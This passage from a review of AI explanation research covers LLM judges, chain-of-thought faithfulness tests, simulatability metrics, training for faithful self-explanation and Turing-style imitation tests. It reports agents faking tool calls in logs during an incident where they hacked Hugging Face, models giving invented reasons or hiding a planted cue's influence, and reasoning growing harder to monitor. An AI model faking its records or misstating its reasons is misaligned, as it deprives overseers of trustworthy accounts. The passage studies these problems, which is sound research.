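
The judge did better when the researchers asked it to check whether each narrative was faithful to the structured report from the full method. It rejected 14 of the 16 narratives that humans had found unfaithful to the original log. It also rejected about 20 of the 70 that humans had accepted, so it would work better for choosing which explanations a person should check than for making the final decision.

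Yang and colleagues found a similar benefit from more detailed instructions. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims in the agents' work reports, GPT-6 Astra detected 59.7% of them. The same model was then told to go through the reports claim by claim, look for the types of error the researchers had identified earlier, and cite the evidence. It detected 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, up from 79%.

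A judge that checks one claim at a time can still be unreliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. In a sample of 99 such claims, the model accepted 67% and a human coder accepted 36%, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Neither figure applies to agents' reports in general, because the sample included only these harder claims.

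Other results are more encouraging. In *SimXAI* (2026), a model and human annotators agreed roughly 90% of the time on whether a conversational system's answers were faithful to the output of its tools. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had people and models rate 24 explanations of software failures. The models passed more explanations than people did. They agreed well with people about causes and useful next steps, but less about whether an explanation was brief enough. Researchers who use a model as a judge therefore need to compare it with people on the same kind of explanation, in a sample that includes enough bad ones. In the Vineis study, the judge agreed with humans about the overall quality of 94% of the full method's narratives, but humans had rated only one of that method's narratives negatively.

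### What the log leaves out

Vineis and colleagues tested their method only on question answering, where it is fairly clear what the user wants. A request like "Find me a nice place to stay" would be harder to split into requirements, because the user may not know what counts as nice until they see some options. The 32 traces that humans checked came from only 12 questions.

An explanation built from a log also depends on the log being complete and genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. An explanation based on such a log would describe actions that never took place, which is a serious problem for anyone using the log as evidence after an incident.

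Even a perfect log may not explain why an agent chose one option over another. Suppose the timetable had listed two buses, the 9 and the 12, that would both get the owner home by six, and SAM had bought a ticket for the 12. The structured report would show that the 12 met every requirement, but so did the 9, so the report wouldn't explain why SAM didn't choose the 9. A planner could explain this by comparing the two plans, and an agent trained with separate rewards could compare its predictions for each bus. A language-model agent's log contains neither comparison.

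Some tools keep track of alternatives. *Atlas* (2026) displays a research agent's run as a tree, with branches for the paths it followed, postponed or ruled out, and gives reasons for those it ruled out. But if SAM never mentioned the 9, its trace doesn't show whether it considered that bus. Even if SAM wrote that it chose the 12 because that bus was less crowded, the owner couldn't be sure that this was the real reason.

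## Do a language model's explanations of itself describe what drove its answer?

A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer or took an action, such as "the 12 bus was less crowded." Many models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the final answer and looks like a record of how the model reached it. But models learn to write both kinds of text largely from what people have written. People often mention crowding when they explain why they took a particular bus, so a model can give crowding as its reason even if crowding made no difference to its choice.

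### How Claude adds 36 and 59

One way to check a self-explanation is to compare it with what happened inside the model. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller Claude models, as it adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimates the size of the answer, while another works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate puts the sum in the nineties, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the method children learn at school, in which they carry the 1.

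Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples, so it developed its own method. Its explanation is therefore a bit like the rationales for Frogger, which also repeated what people would say, although Claude both did the sum and explained it.

The schoolbook method justifies the answer well, and Claude's mistake about how it reached that answer does little harm if the user only wants the sum. But the mistake could mislead someone who wants to know when Claude will go wrong. They might expect errors only in sums that involve carrying, whereas a poor estimate could make any sum wrong.

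The researchers also compared chains of thought with the computation behind them. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its text matched an intermediate step they found inside the model, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that led to the hinted result. Readers can find all three kinds of text equally convincing.

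Finding a concept inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the researchers also changed some of the concepts they found. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude internally represented "Texas" on the way to "Austin". When the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California", the answer became "Sacramento", which shows that the answer depended on that step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical details of these cases.

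This evidence on faithfulness is about as direct as any available, but it covers very little. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so the model may have done a calculation that the method didn't detect. Some of what the method shows may also come from the tools rather than the model. At the time, a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, while an agent's log can contain many thousands.

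### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Most researchers therefore test explanations by changing a model's input and seeing whether its answer changes. In a common test, the model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once in its original form and once with an added cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

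Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, credit Turpin and colleagues with drawing wide attention to this problem in 2023. The 2023 tests showed that models interpret the evidence in a question selectively, to support a conclusion that something else seems to have already determined. Hase and Potts found that one set of cues, including the user's own opinion and a leaked answer key, still changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 35% of the time on a standard collection of exam questions.

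A cue test can reveal that a model's explanation omits an influence, but only the one the experimenter planted. The test also requires that the cue change the model's answer, which happens less often with newer models. A model unaffected by the cue has no such influence to report, so it passes the test without showing whether it would report the influences that do affect it.

Two reports from late 2026 indicate that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers: OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

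### Measuring what an explanation lets someone predict

Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason. If that is true, the model may well give a different answer for a younger patient with the same symptoms, and someone who has read the explanation should be able to predict this. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict what the system does on other inputs. They call it counterfactual simulatability when those inputs are altered versions of the original.

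Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure it as follows:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question.
3. A predictor, which sees the first question and its answer but no explanation, predicts how the model will answer the similar question.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
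5. The model answers the similar question, and the researchers check both predictions.

Call the predictor's accuracy A₀ without explanations and A₁ with them. The obvious measure is the difference, A₁ − A₀, but this is unfair to explanations of behaviour that was already easy to predict. If the predictor is right 95% of the time without any explanation, even a perfect one can add only five points. The most that explanations can add is the predictor's original error rate, 1 − A₀. Dividing by this gives the normalized simulatability gain:

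(A₁ − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or one third. In 100 predictions, the predictor made 30 mistakes without explanations and 20 with them, which is a third fewer. This is a net figure, so the explanations may have corrected 14 mistakes and caused four new ones. A gain of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they didn't help overall, and a negative number means that the predictor did better without them.

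The measure tests whether an explanation identifies what the answer depends on, not whether it describes how the model worked the answer out. A false account of the method can still lead to correct predictions. For example, someone who believed Claude's claim that it carries the 1 would correctly predict that it gives 96 for 37 + 59.

The results also depend heavily on which similar questions are chosen. If a question is too different, the predictor needs information that the explanation was not meant to contain. In an example from earlier research, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The predictor then has to guess whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, but the explanation doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. Changing one detail at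 a time can instead produce nonsensical cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried an existing method on medical records, it generated a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

They therefore used existing records from six datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, incomes, staff leaving a company and customers of a bank. The staff records are artificial, but the others come from real cases. They based each similar question on another record in the same dataset that differed in at most two details. A seventh dataset contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, which the researchers generated and paired separately. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of the seven datasets.

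### What the explanations of 18 models were worth

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models and averaged the results over five predictors, which were also language models. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with normalized gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%.

| Model | Predictors' accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalized gain | Explanations after which every predictor was wrong |
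|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear link between a model's ability and the value of its explanations. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. In the Qwen 3 family, where the researchers could read the full chains of thought, the chains helped predictors less than the explanations written for users, despite being more than five times as long. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the important points were harder to find in the chains of thought, and that only the explanations had to name the factors that mattered.

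No explanation could have made every prediction correct, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But this inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall. It limited the possible gain for Qwen 3 32B to 77.8%, and the model's explanations achieved 35.6%.

The gain also varied widely by subject. Across all models, it was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, which means its explanations hurt more than they helped.

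Even a positive gain doesn't show that a model's explanation contains special information about that model, since any sensible comment on an answer might help a predictor. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping each explanation for one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in her thirties with a degree, a low salary, an entry-level job and less than three years at her company would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasized that her pay and position were low for her age and education. The predictors had to predict each model's answer to a similar question, about an employee with more years at the company and a higher degree. GPT-5.2 answered that this employee would stay, and Claude that she would leave. All five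 predictors got both answers right with the model's own explanation and both wrong with the other model's.

In each of the five model families, a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gains were 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models, so the other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

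Mayne and colleagues attribute the remainder to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that an outsider can't get from its questions and answers. Some of it could come from the chain of thought, which only the model had when it wrote the explanation. But the Gemma models had an advantage too, and they don't write a chain of thought. A simpler possibility is that an explanation can help a predictor without the model having examined how it reached that particular answer. For example, a model that generally treats a short time at a company as a warning sign will tend to mention it in its explanation and also to answer accordingly.

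The same explanations seem less faithful when the predictor is more capable. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest predictor, was right 79.4% of the time without explanations and 84.2% with them, while Qwen 3 32B went from 65.0% to 76.9%. Explanations therefore eliminated about 23% of Gemini's errors and 34% of Qwen's. One reason for the difference is that all the predictors predicted a new answer too often, and a strong predictor has less of this bias to correct. Without explanations, Qwen 3 32B predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the model kept its answer. Explanations reduced this to 20.4%.

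### A principle that lasted for one question

The last column of the table shows cases where every predictor read the explanation and still made the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call such explanations "highly misleading" and put their share at 5% to 15%, depending on the model. The term fits some of the examples, but it is a little too strong for the whole group, which includes cases that the predictors would also have got wrong without the explanation.

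In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues ahead, it will hit a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead and explained that "maintaining the current trajectory (when braking is unavailable) is generally preferred over swerving". The researchers then put the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Under that principle, the car should still have continued ahead, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

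In both versions, the models chose the outcome that killed the men and spared the women. The explanations never gave sex as a reason, although it was the only thing that had changed. Each model answered each version once, so chance may have affected the results, and in another dilemma GPT-5.2 stated that its choice was arbitrary. Repeating the questions would show how often the choice depends on sex.

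Another explanation, of a more ordinary decision, left out race and marital status. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a managerial job earned more than $50,000 a year in 1994, and gave her occupation as the main reason. When the record described a Black, divorced woman with the same job, education and hours, the model predicted that she earned less. Since race and marital status both changed, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

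Despite these cases, the wider results don't suggest that models systematically hide their social biases. In the income data, explanations were no more likely to mislead all the predictors when race, sex or age changed than when those stayed the same. They were more likely to do so when education or occupation changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble explaining how they use the relevant facts. These results are averages, so an explanation could still hide a bias in an individual case, as it may have for the woman in the second record.

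### When people make the predictions

Language models made all the predictions in that study, but explanations are usually meant for people. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer, and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they did the same with an explanation from GPT-4.

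| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The normalized gain is 0.020 ÷ 0.386, or about 5%. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, so many participants must have felt surer of predictions that were still wrong. The study had no group that took a second look without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the same problem again.

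Participants' comments on their predictions show that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that clearly covered the follow-up question. It didn't help much when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not addressed. Some explanations misled people, who relied on a convincing detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Some people changed a correct prediction after reading such a detail. Readers can therefore misjudge which part of an explanation matters, even when each sentence in it is reasonable.

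Language models that did the same task benefited far more. On average, the weaker of two models gained about 30 percentage points in accuracy and the stronger gained about 15. These models could decline to guess, so part of their improvement may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people had answered, a model's predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin tosses. A language model is therefore a poor substitute for a human reader in this kind of test.

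The study doesn't refute Mayne and colleagues, because it tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on general-knowledge questions. These differ from decisions about patients or employees, where all the relevant facts are listed. Explanations from newer models may help people more. But the gains of up to 36.5% were in what other language models learned from the explanations, and the only human result here is much smaller.

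### Explaining behaviour that nobody expected

Miller's survey found that people mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour, whereas Mayne's questions were not chosen for being surprising. Its system, CHIVE, gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with users, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model picks out an odd behaviour and tries to find its cause. To do this, it makes 5 to 15 changes to the prompt and checks how often the behaviour still occurs. Another model then judges how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

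In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returned 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the program does, the mistake occurred only once in 30 responses, so the names had evidently misled the model. In another case, a request for a light-hearted comedy produced a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story was a comedy.

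Mayne's results may not carry over to behaviour like this. A question about a patient lists the facts that could matter, and the model's explanation picks out some of them. Few people would think of the cause of Gemma's mistake as a reason, so a model that has learned to explain from human examples is unlikely to mention it. Self-explanations may therefore work better for routine decisions than for the odd behaviour that leads people to ask for an explanation.

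Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to test whether reading a model's internal activity helps predict which changes to a prompt will matter. The test was demanding because even the changes that made no difference had seemed promising enough to try. The researchers gave a strong predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools that translate the internal activity into words, but none improved its predictions.

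The tools usually identified both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For the changes that did affect behaviour, one tool's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor could read the internal activity but not alter it, unlike the researchers who swapped Texas for California.

### Training models to give accurate accounts

If models learn to explain themselves from human examples, they might do better with examples based on their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues cite several projects from 2025 as evidence that extra training can make models report internal information more accurately. Some trained models to explain their own computations, reveal hidden objectives or write "confessions". In another, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to describe how they weigh options, such as hypothetical flats. This training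 relied on knowing the models' true preferences beforehand, which researchers seldom know outside an experiment.

Hase and Potts instead derive the correct explanation from what the model does. Their method, counterfactual simulation training, works like this when it uses planted cues:

1. The model answers a question with a cue and again without it.
2. A second model reads the chain of thought from the version with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
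3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its chain of thought to state the cue's influence correctly.
4. The researchers train the model to write more like the accurate versions and less like the inaccurate ones.

Training doesn't discourage the model from following the cue. It may go on deferring to Stanford professors as long as its chain of thought makes this clear.

Ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure of success. If a cue changes 35 of 100 answers, a reader who always assumes that it had no effect is right 65 times but never detects an influence. Hase and Potts therefore multiply the share of real influences that a reader detects by the share of unaffected answers that the reader identifies as unaffected, then take the square root, so a reader who never detects an influence scores zero.

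On this measure, training improved results by about 35 points. But on more general variations of a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, prediction accuracy rose by only two points. The improvement also did not carry over from cues that support an answer to cues that count against one. The models had apparently learned to report a certain kind of influence without becoming much better at explaining themselves in general.

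Karvonen and colleagues achieved broader improvement with a simpler task. They showed models their own earlier responses and trained them to answer yes-or-no questions such as "If the parameters max/min were renamed to a/b, would your description change?" The correct answers came from the CHIVE experiments. The trained models also did substantially better on new kinds of behaviour, on prompts from another source and on planted cues, none of which appeared in training.

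The drawback is that someone must already suspect the right cause to ask about it, and could instead just change the prompt and see what happens. An open explanation would be more useful because it could reveal a cause nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to produce open explanations, but the results were weaker and mixed.

Other researchers are experimenting with different rewards. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for mentioning a factor if it changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it didn't. *Self-CTRL* (2026) scores explanations by how well they help an outsider predict the model's behaviour. By that standard, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" is an excellent explanation if it is true, because users can predict exactly which prompts the model will refuse. The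 policy is still bad, because it rejects some harmless requests and accepts some dangerous ones.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward chains of thought for containing information about the final output, which doesn't require anyone to label the true causes. They tested this on three models whose chains of thought had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had shortened them. The new training made all three easier to monitor by reading their reasoning. With other models, it made unsafe responses easier to predict. However, a chain of thought can contain information about an answer and still omit its cause. If a model picks B because a professor favours it and then writes three good arguments for B, anyone reading the arguments can predict the answer but won't learn that the professor's preference led to it.

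## Should an explanation be judged by whether it could pass for a human's?

An imitation test scores an explanation by whether it resembles, or passes for, one given by a human. Unlike a test of whether the explanation is faithful, it doesn't require researchers to look inside the system or run it again on altered inputs. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

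### Three ways to run the test

The most direct way to test whether an explanation could pass for a human's is to show it to people and ask whether a human or a machine produced it. If they do no better than guessing, the explanation passes. Ehsan and colleagues used a milder version of this test when they asked how human the rationales for Frogger sounded.

A cheaper method uses no judges. Researchers collect explanations that people wrote, and a program counts the words or short phrases that a machine's explanation shares with them. Suppose someone explained SAM's purchase by writing "The bus was the quickest way home". The explanation "The bus was the cheapest way home" shares six of its seven words with this but gives a different reason. "The bus was first on the list", the true explanation in the earlier example, shares only four. Some scoring methods also count synonyms as matches,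 but an explanation still scores higher for agreeing with a person who may know nothing about SAM's list.

A high overlap score may not even show that an explanation would pass for a human's. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, ran imitation tests on six tasks, including writing image captions and holding conversations. They found that success at passing for human was only very weakly related to standard performance measures, though none of the tasks involved explanations.

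*A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method in which a lead expert sets a series of tasks, and each one goes at random to either an AI system or a human expert. The lead expert accepts or rejects each solution according to written guidelines, without having to guess who produced it or knowing that a machine is involved. For example, one medical laboratory might send specimens to another and check the results, unaware that a machine had analysed some of them.

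The outcome is a pair of acceptance rates:

- p_S = the system's accepted solutions ÷ all the system's solutions
- p_E = the human expert's accepted solutions ÷ all the human expert's solutions

If the lead expert accepts 45 of the system's 50 solutions and 40 of the human expert's 50, then p_S is 0.9 and p_E is 0.8. Similar rates mean that the system performs like the human expert, and a much higher p_S means that it performs better. In Turing's game, by contrast, the best a machine can do is pass for a person.

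Solutions can include explanations, and Saralajew and colleagues designed an experiment to measure what the explanations add. The system has to identify a digit in a pattern of coloured dots, like those in tests for colour blindness, and highlight where it is. The lead expert has a slight colour deficiency and may accept an answer only after seeing the digit, which normally takes a long look. If the highlighting helps, the lead expert will accept more answers within a short time limit. The experiment, which Saralajew and colleagues had not yet run, would show whether an explanation helps someone check an answer. But highlighting from a separate program that only located the digit would help just as much, even if the system had based its answer on something else in the image.

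### The case for copying people

People have a lifetime of practice with human explanations, so they know roughly what these leave out, when to be suspicious and what to ask next. If a machine's explanation takes the same form, they can use these skills without learning to read bar charts of predicted rewards or lists of goal conflicts. Miller's finding that people expect explanations to be contrastive supports this.

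Saralajew and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed standard for assessing explanations. Imitation tests also don't need one, because a judge can compare a machine's explanation with a human colleague's without a theory of what makes either one good. The judge needs only the explanations, so the same test works for a planner, a learned policy or a language model, even if the developer keeps the system's workings secret.

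Another advantage is that the test compares the machine with a human. A hospital thinking of replacing a technician with a machine wants that comparison, and simulatability tests don't provide it. Saralajew and colleagues add that simulatability tests depend on the abilities of the people making the predictions, so a system could score badly because it is better at the task than they are.

This is a good reason to use imitation tests to check whether people can understand and would accept an explanation. Developers would need a stronger argument to treat a pass as a sign of a good explanation, because explanations can pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with their quality.

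### Three highlighted words

Biessmann and Treu (2021), in *A Turing Test for Transparency*, were the first to propose a test of whether people can tell machine explanations from human ones. They trained a simple program on 25,000 film reviews to classify a review as positive or negative from its words. They recruited 145 people online, who each judged five reviews and marked the three words that had mattered most. Each person then saw five other reviews, each with a verdict and three highlighted words, and had to say whether the verdict and highlights came from a human or the program.

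Biessmann and Treu excluded people who had misjudged too many of the reviews. The remaining 133 participants identified the source of an explanation correctly 53% of the time. Someone who always answered "human" would have done just as well, because people had produced 359 of the 670 explanations in the analysis.

The format made it easy for the program to pass, since three highlighted words have no grammar, tone or argument that could reveal a machine. In positive reviews, people and the program both picked words like "brilliant" and "superb", but only people picked "hilarious" and only the program picked "family". When Biessmann and Treu trained a similar program to identify whether a person or a machine had picked the words, it did slightly but significantly better than people once it had seen more than 30 examples.

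Passing the test did not show that the highlighted words had led to the program's verdicts. They probably had some influence, because the program judged reviews by their words. But a program that highlighted any three strong adjectives might have passed too, whatever it based its verdicts on.

Biessmann and Treu regard an explanation that passes for a human's as both an achievement and a warning. They cite research in which people followed a system's wrong predictions when the explanation seemed intuitive or human. Other research found that people trust humans more than AI systems, even when they know the humans perform worse. A machine whose explanations pass for human may therefore get more trust than it deserves. Biessmann and Treu see the test partly as a way to identify explanations that carry this risk, although their experiment did not measure whether people followed the program when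 it was wrong.

### Better reasons and worse spelling

A machine can fail an imitation test even though people prefer its reasons. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave 286 Americans ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best written by 68 university students. Participants first compared the passages without being told who wrote them. They rated GPT-4's as more intelligent, rational and trustworthy, and only seven people suspected that a machine had written any of them.

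The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They were right about 71% of the time, so GPT-4 failed the test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of GPT-4's passages may have helped participants identify them, though participants most often cited word choice and length. A test based on acceptance, like the one Saralajew and colleagues propose, would probably have favoured GPT-4.

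Changes unrelated to an explanation's content can also help it pass for a human's. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected decisions and written justifications for 60 moral and everyday scenarios from people and from two old models in the GPT-3.5 family. New participants, who earned a small bonus for each correct answer, identified the source 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They tended to attribute a justification to a human if it was short, contained typing errors or used the word "I".

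Garcia and colleagues then had a language model rewrite one set of justifications to make them shorter, add typing errors and imitate human examples. This made the machine's justifications significantly harder to spot, and accuracy fell below 60% in the most emotionally difficult scenarios. The rewriting did not change the decisions or the process behind them, so a developer could raise an explanation's score on such a test by adding spelling mistakes.

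Participants were also less likely to agree with a justification if they believed a machine had written it, whoever the real author was. This supports Saralajew and colleagues' decision to hide the machine's involvement from the lead expert. They had criticised Biessmann and Treu's test for telling judges that a machine was involved, because this could prejudice them against it. But disliking a justification may also lead people to attribute it to a machine.

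### When the judge misses the difference

If people can't tell a machine's text from a human's, the texts may not differ, or people may have missed the difference. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) aimed to separate these possibilities with 3,824 human judges. Each judge read a short story involving something like deception or irony, then two correct answers to a question about what a character was thinking or doing, one from a person and the other from GPT-4 or GPT-5. Some judges had to pick out the human's answer and others the machine's. The two models did the same task, each judging its own generation's answers against human ones.

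The researchers measured how well judges could tell the answers apart. A score of 0 is what a judge would get by guessing, and a negative score means the judge tended to pick the wrong answer.

| Judge and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for the machine's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People looking for the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The model looking for the machine's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
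| The model looking for the human's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to spot than GPT-4's, but GPT-5 itself recognised them easily. A simple classifier that compared answers on 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5's answers were therefore somewhat more like human ones than GPT-4's were, but they still differed in ways that most people overlooked.

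People apparently still treated length as a sign of a machine. This clue had worked for GPT-4, whose answers were longer than human ones, but GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer. Dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors would have been better clues, and frequent chatbot users, who relied on these more, were more successful. The classifier had an advantage because it had learned from labelled examples, while each person judged a single pair without practice. Still, its success shows that text can pass as human because of the judges' limits, and that the same text might fail once people learn what to look for.

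The answers in this study were about characters in stories, not the models' own actions, so the results don't show how well people would recognise an agent's explanation of what it did.

Judges used to identify AI much more reliably when they could ask questions. Zhang and colleagues found that people who read finished conversations correctly identified AI speakers only 47% of the time. When judges could question both a person and GPT-3.5, they always identified the machine. But in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), GPT-4.5 often passed as human under such questioning. Participants chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular character, they chose it 73% of the time.

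The character was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture. According to figures reproduced in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026), GPT-4.5 passed as human in 76% of conversations with one group of participants and 69% with another when it played this role. When it was told only to convince the questioner that it was human, the figures were 42% and 28%, so the same model could pass or fail depending on whether it played the character.

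*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for making the test harder instead of abandoning it. Questioners would have strong incentives to ask difficult questions, and the human they compare the machine with could be an expert. Passing would be more impressive, but the test could become worse at judging explanations. To convince an expert questioner, a machine has to give the reasons a person would give and hide any sign that it works differently. Claude's false claim that it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 would help it pass, because an accurate description of its method would reveal that it is a machine.

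### Do people know their own reasons?

A defender of imitation tests might reply that people's explanations aren't always faithful either. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone who doesn't know the real answer makes one up without meaning to deceive. If people often confabulate about their own choices, it may seem unfair to demand more from a machine.

A classic example is an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which *Stranger than Fiction* describes. As part of a supposed consumer survey, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the rightmost pair. When asked why, they gave various reasons but never mentioned its position.

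In other experiments, people explained choices they had not made. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes a study in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then gave their reasons. In some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, so that participants were looking at the face they had rejected. They reported the swap in only 13% of these trials, and otherwise usually explained why they had preferred that face. They may have noticed more swaps than they reported, since the paper presents evidence of hidden detection from people's behaviour and pupil size.

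Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people explain a choice by judging which causes would plausibly lead to it, not by observing their own thinking. On this account, people's explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible, but even then only by coincidence.

More recent evidence suggests that people sometimes know more than this. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films. Every option had nine features, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had mattered. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the participants' choices.

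On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without those participants, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Perhaps participants had simply noticed a pattern in their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed all of a person's choices to someone else, who earned money for working out what had mattered to that person. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that people had some direct knowledge of how they chose. (Mayne and colleagues used similar reasoning when they swapped one model's explanations for another's.)

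The older and newer findings can be reconciled. Few people would think of a stocking's position on a table as a reason for choosing it, while the size of a home is an obvious reason to choose it. Language models' self-explanations may likewise be more accurate when the real cause is also a plausible reason.

Zhao and colleagues compared people and GPT-5 more directly by asking all their judges to explain how they had made their choice. They checked whether the features that judges mentioned were the ones that predicted their choices. GPT-5 named many of the right features but was wrong about how it had used some of them. For example, it reported treating greater detail as a sign of a machine, but its choices suggested the opposite. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match between its explanations and its choices was about 0.30, significantly lower than for people. However, each person explained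 only one choice and the researchers averaged these explanations, so the result doesn't show how well any individual understood their own judgement.

People sometimes invent reasons for their choices, but this doesn't strengthen the case for imitation tests, because an explanation that resembles theirs may resemble an invented one. When people explain their choices accurately, they seem to draw partly on knowledge of how they chose. A program can copy what they say without knowing how it made its own choices.

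### Questioning a system as one would a person

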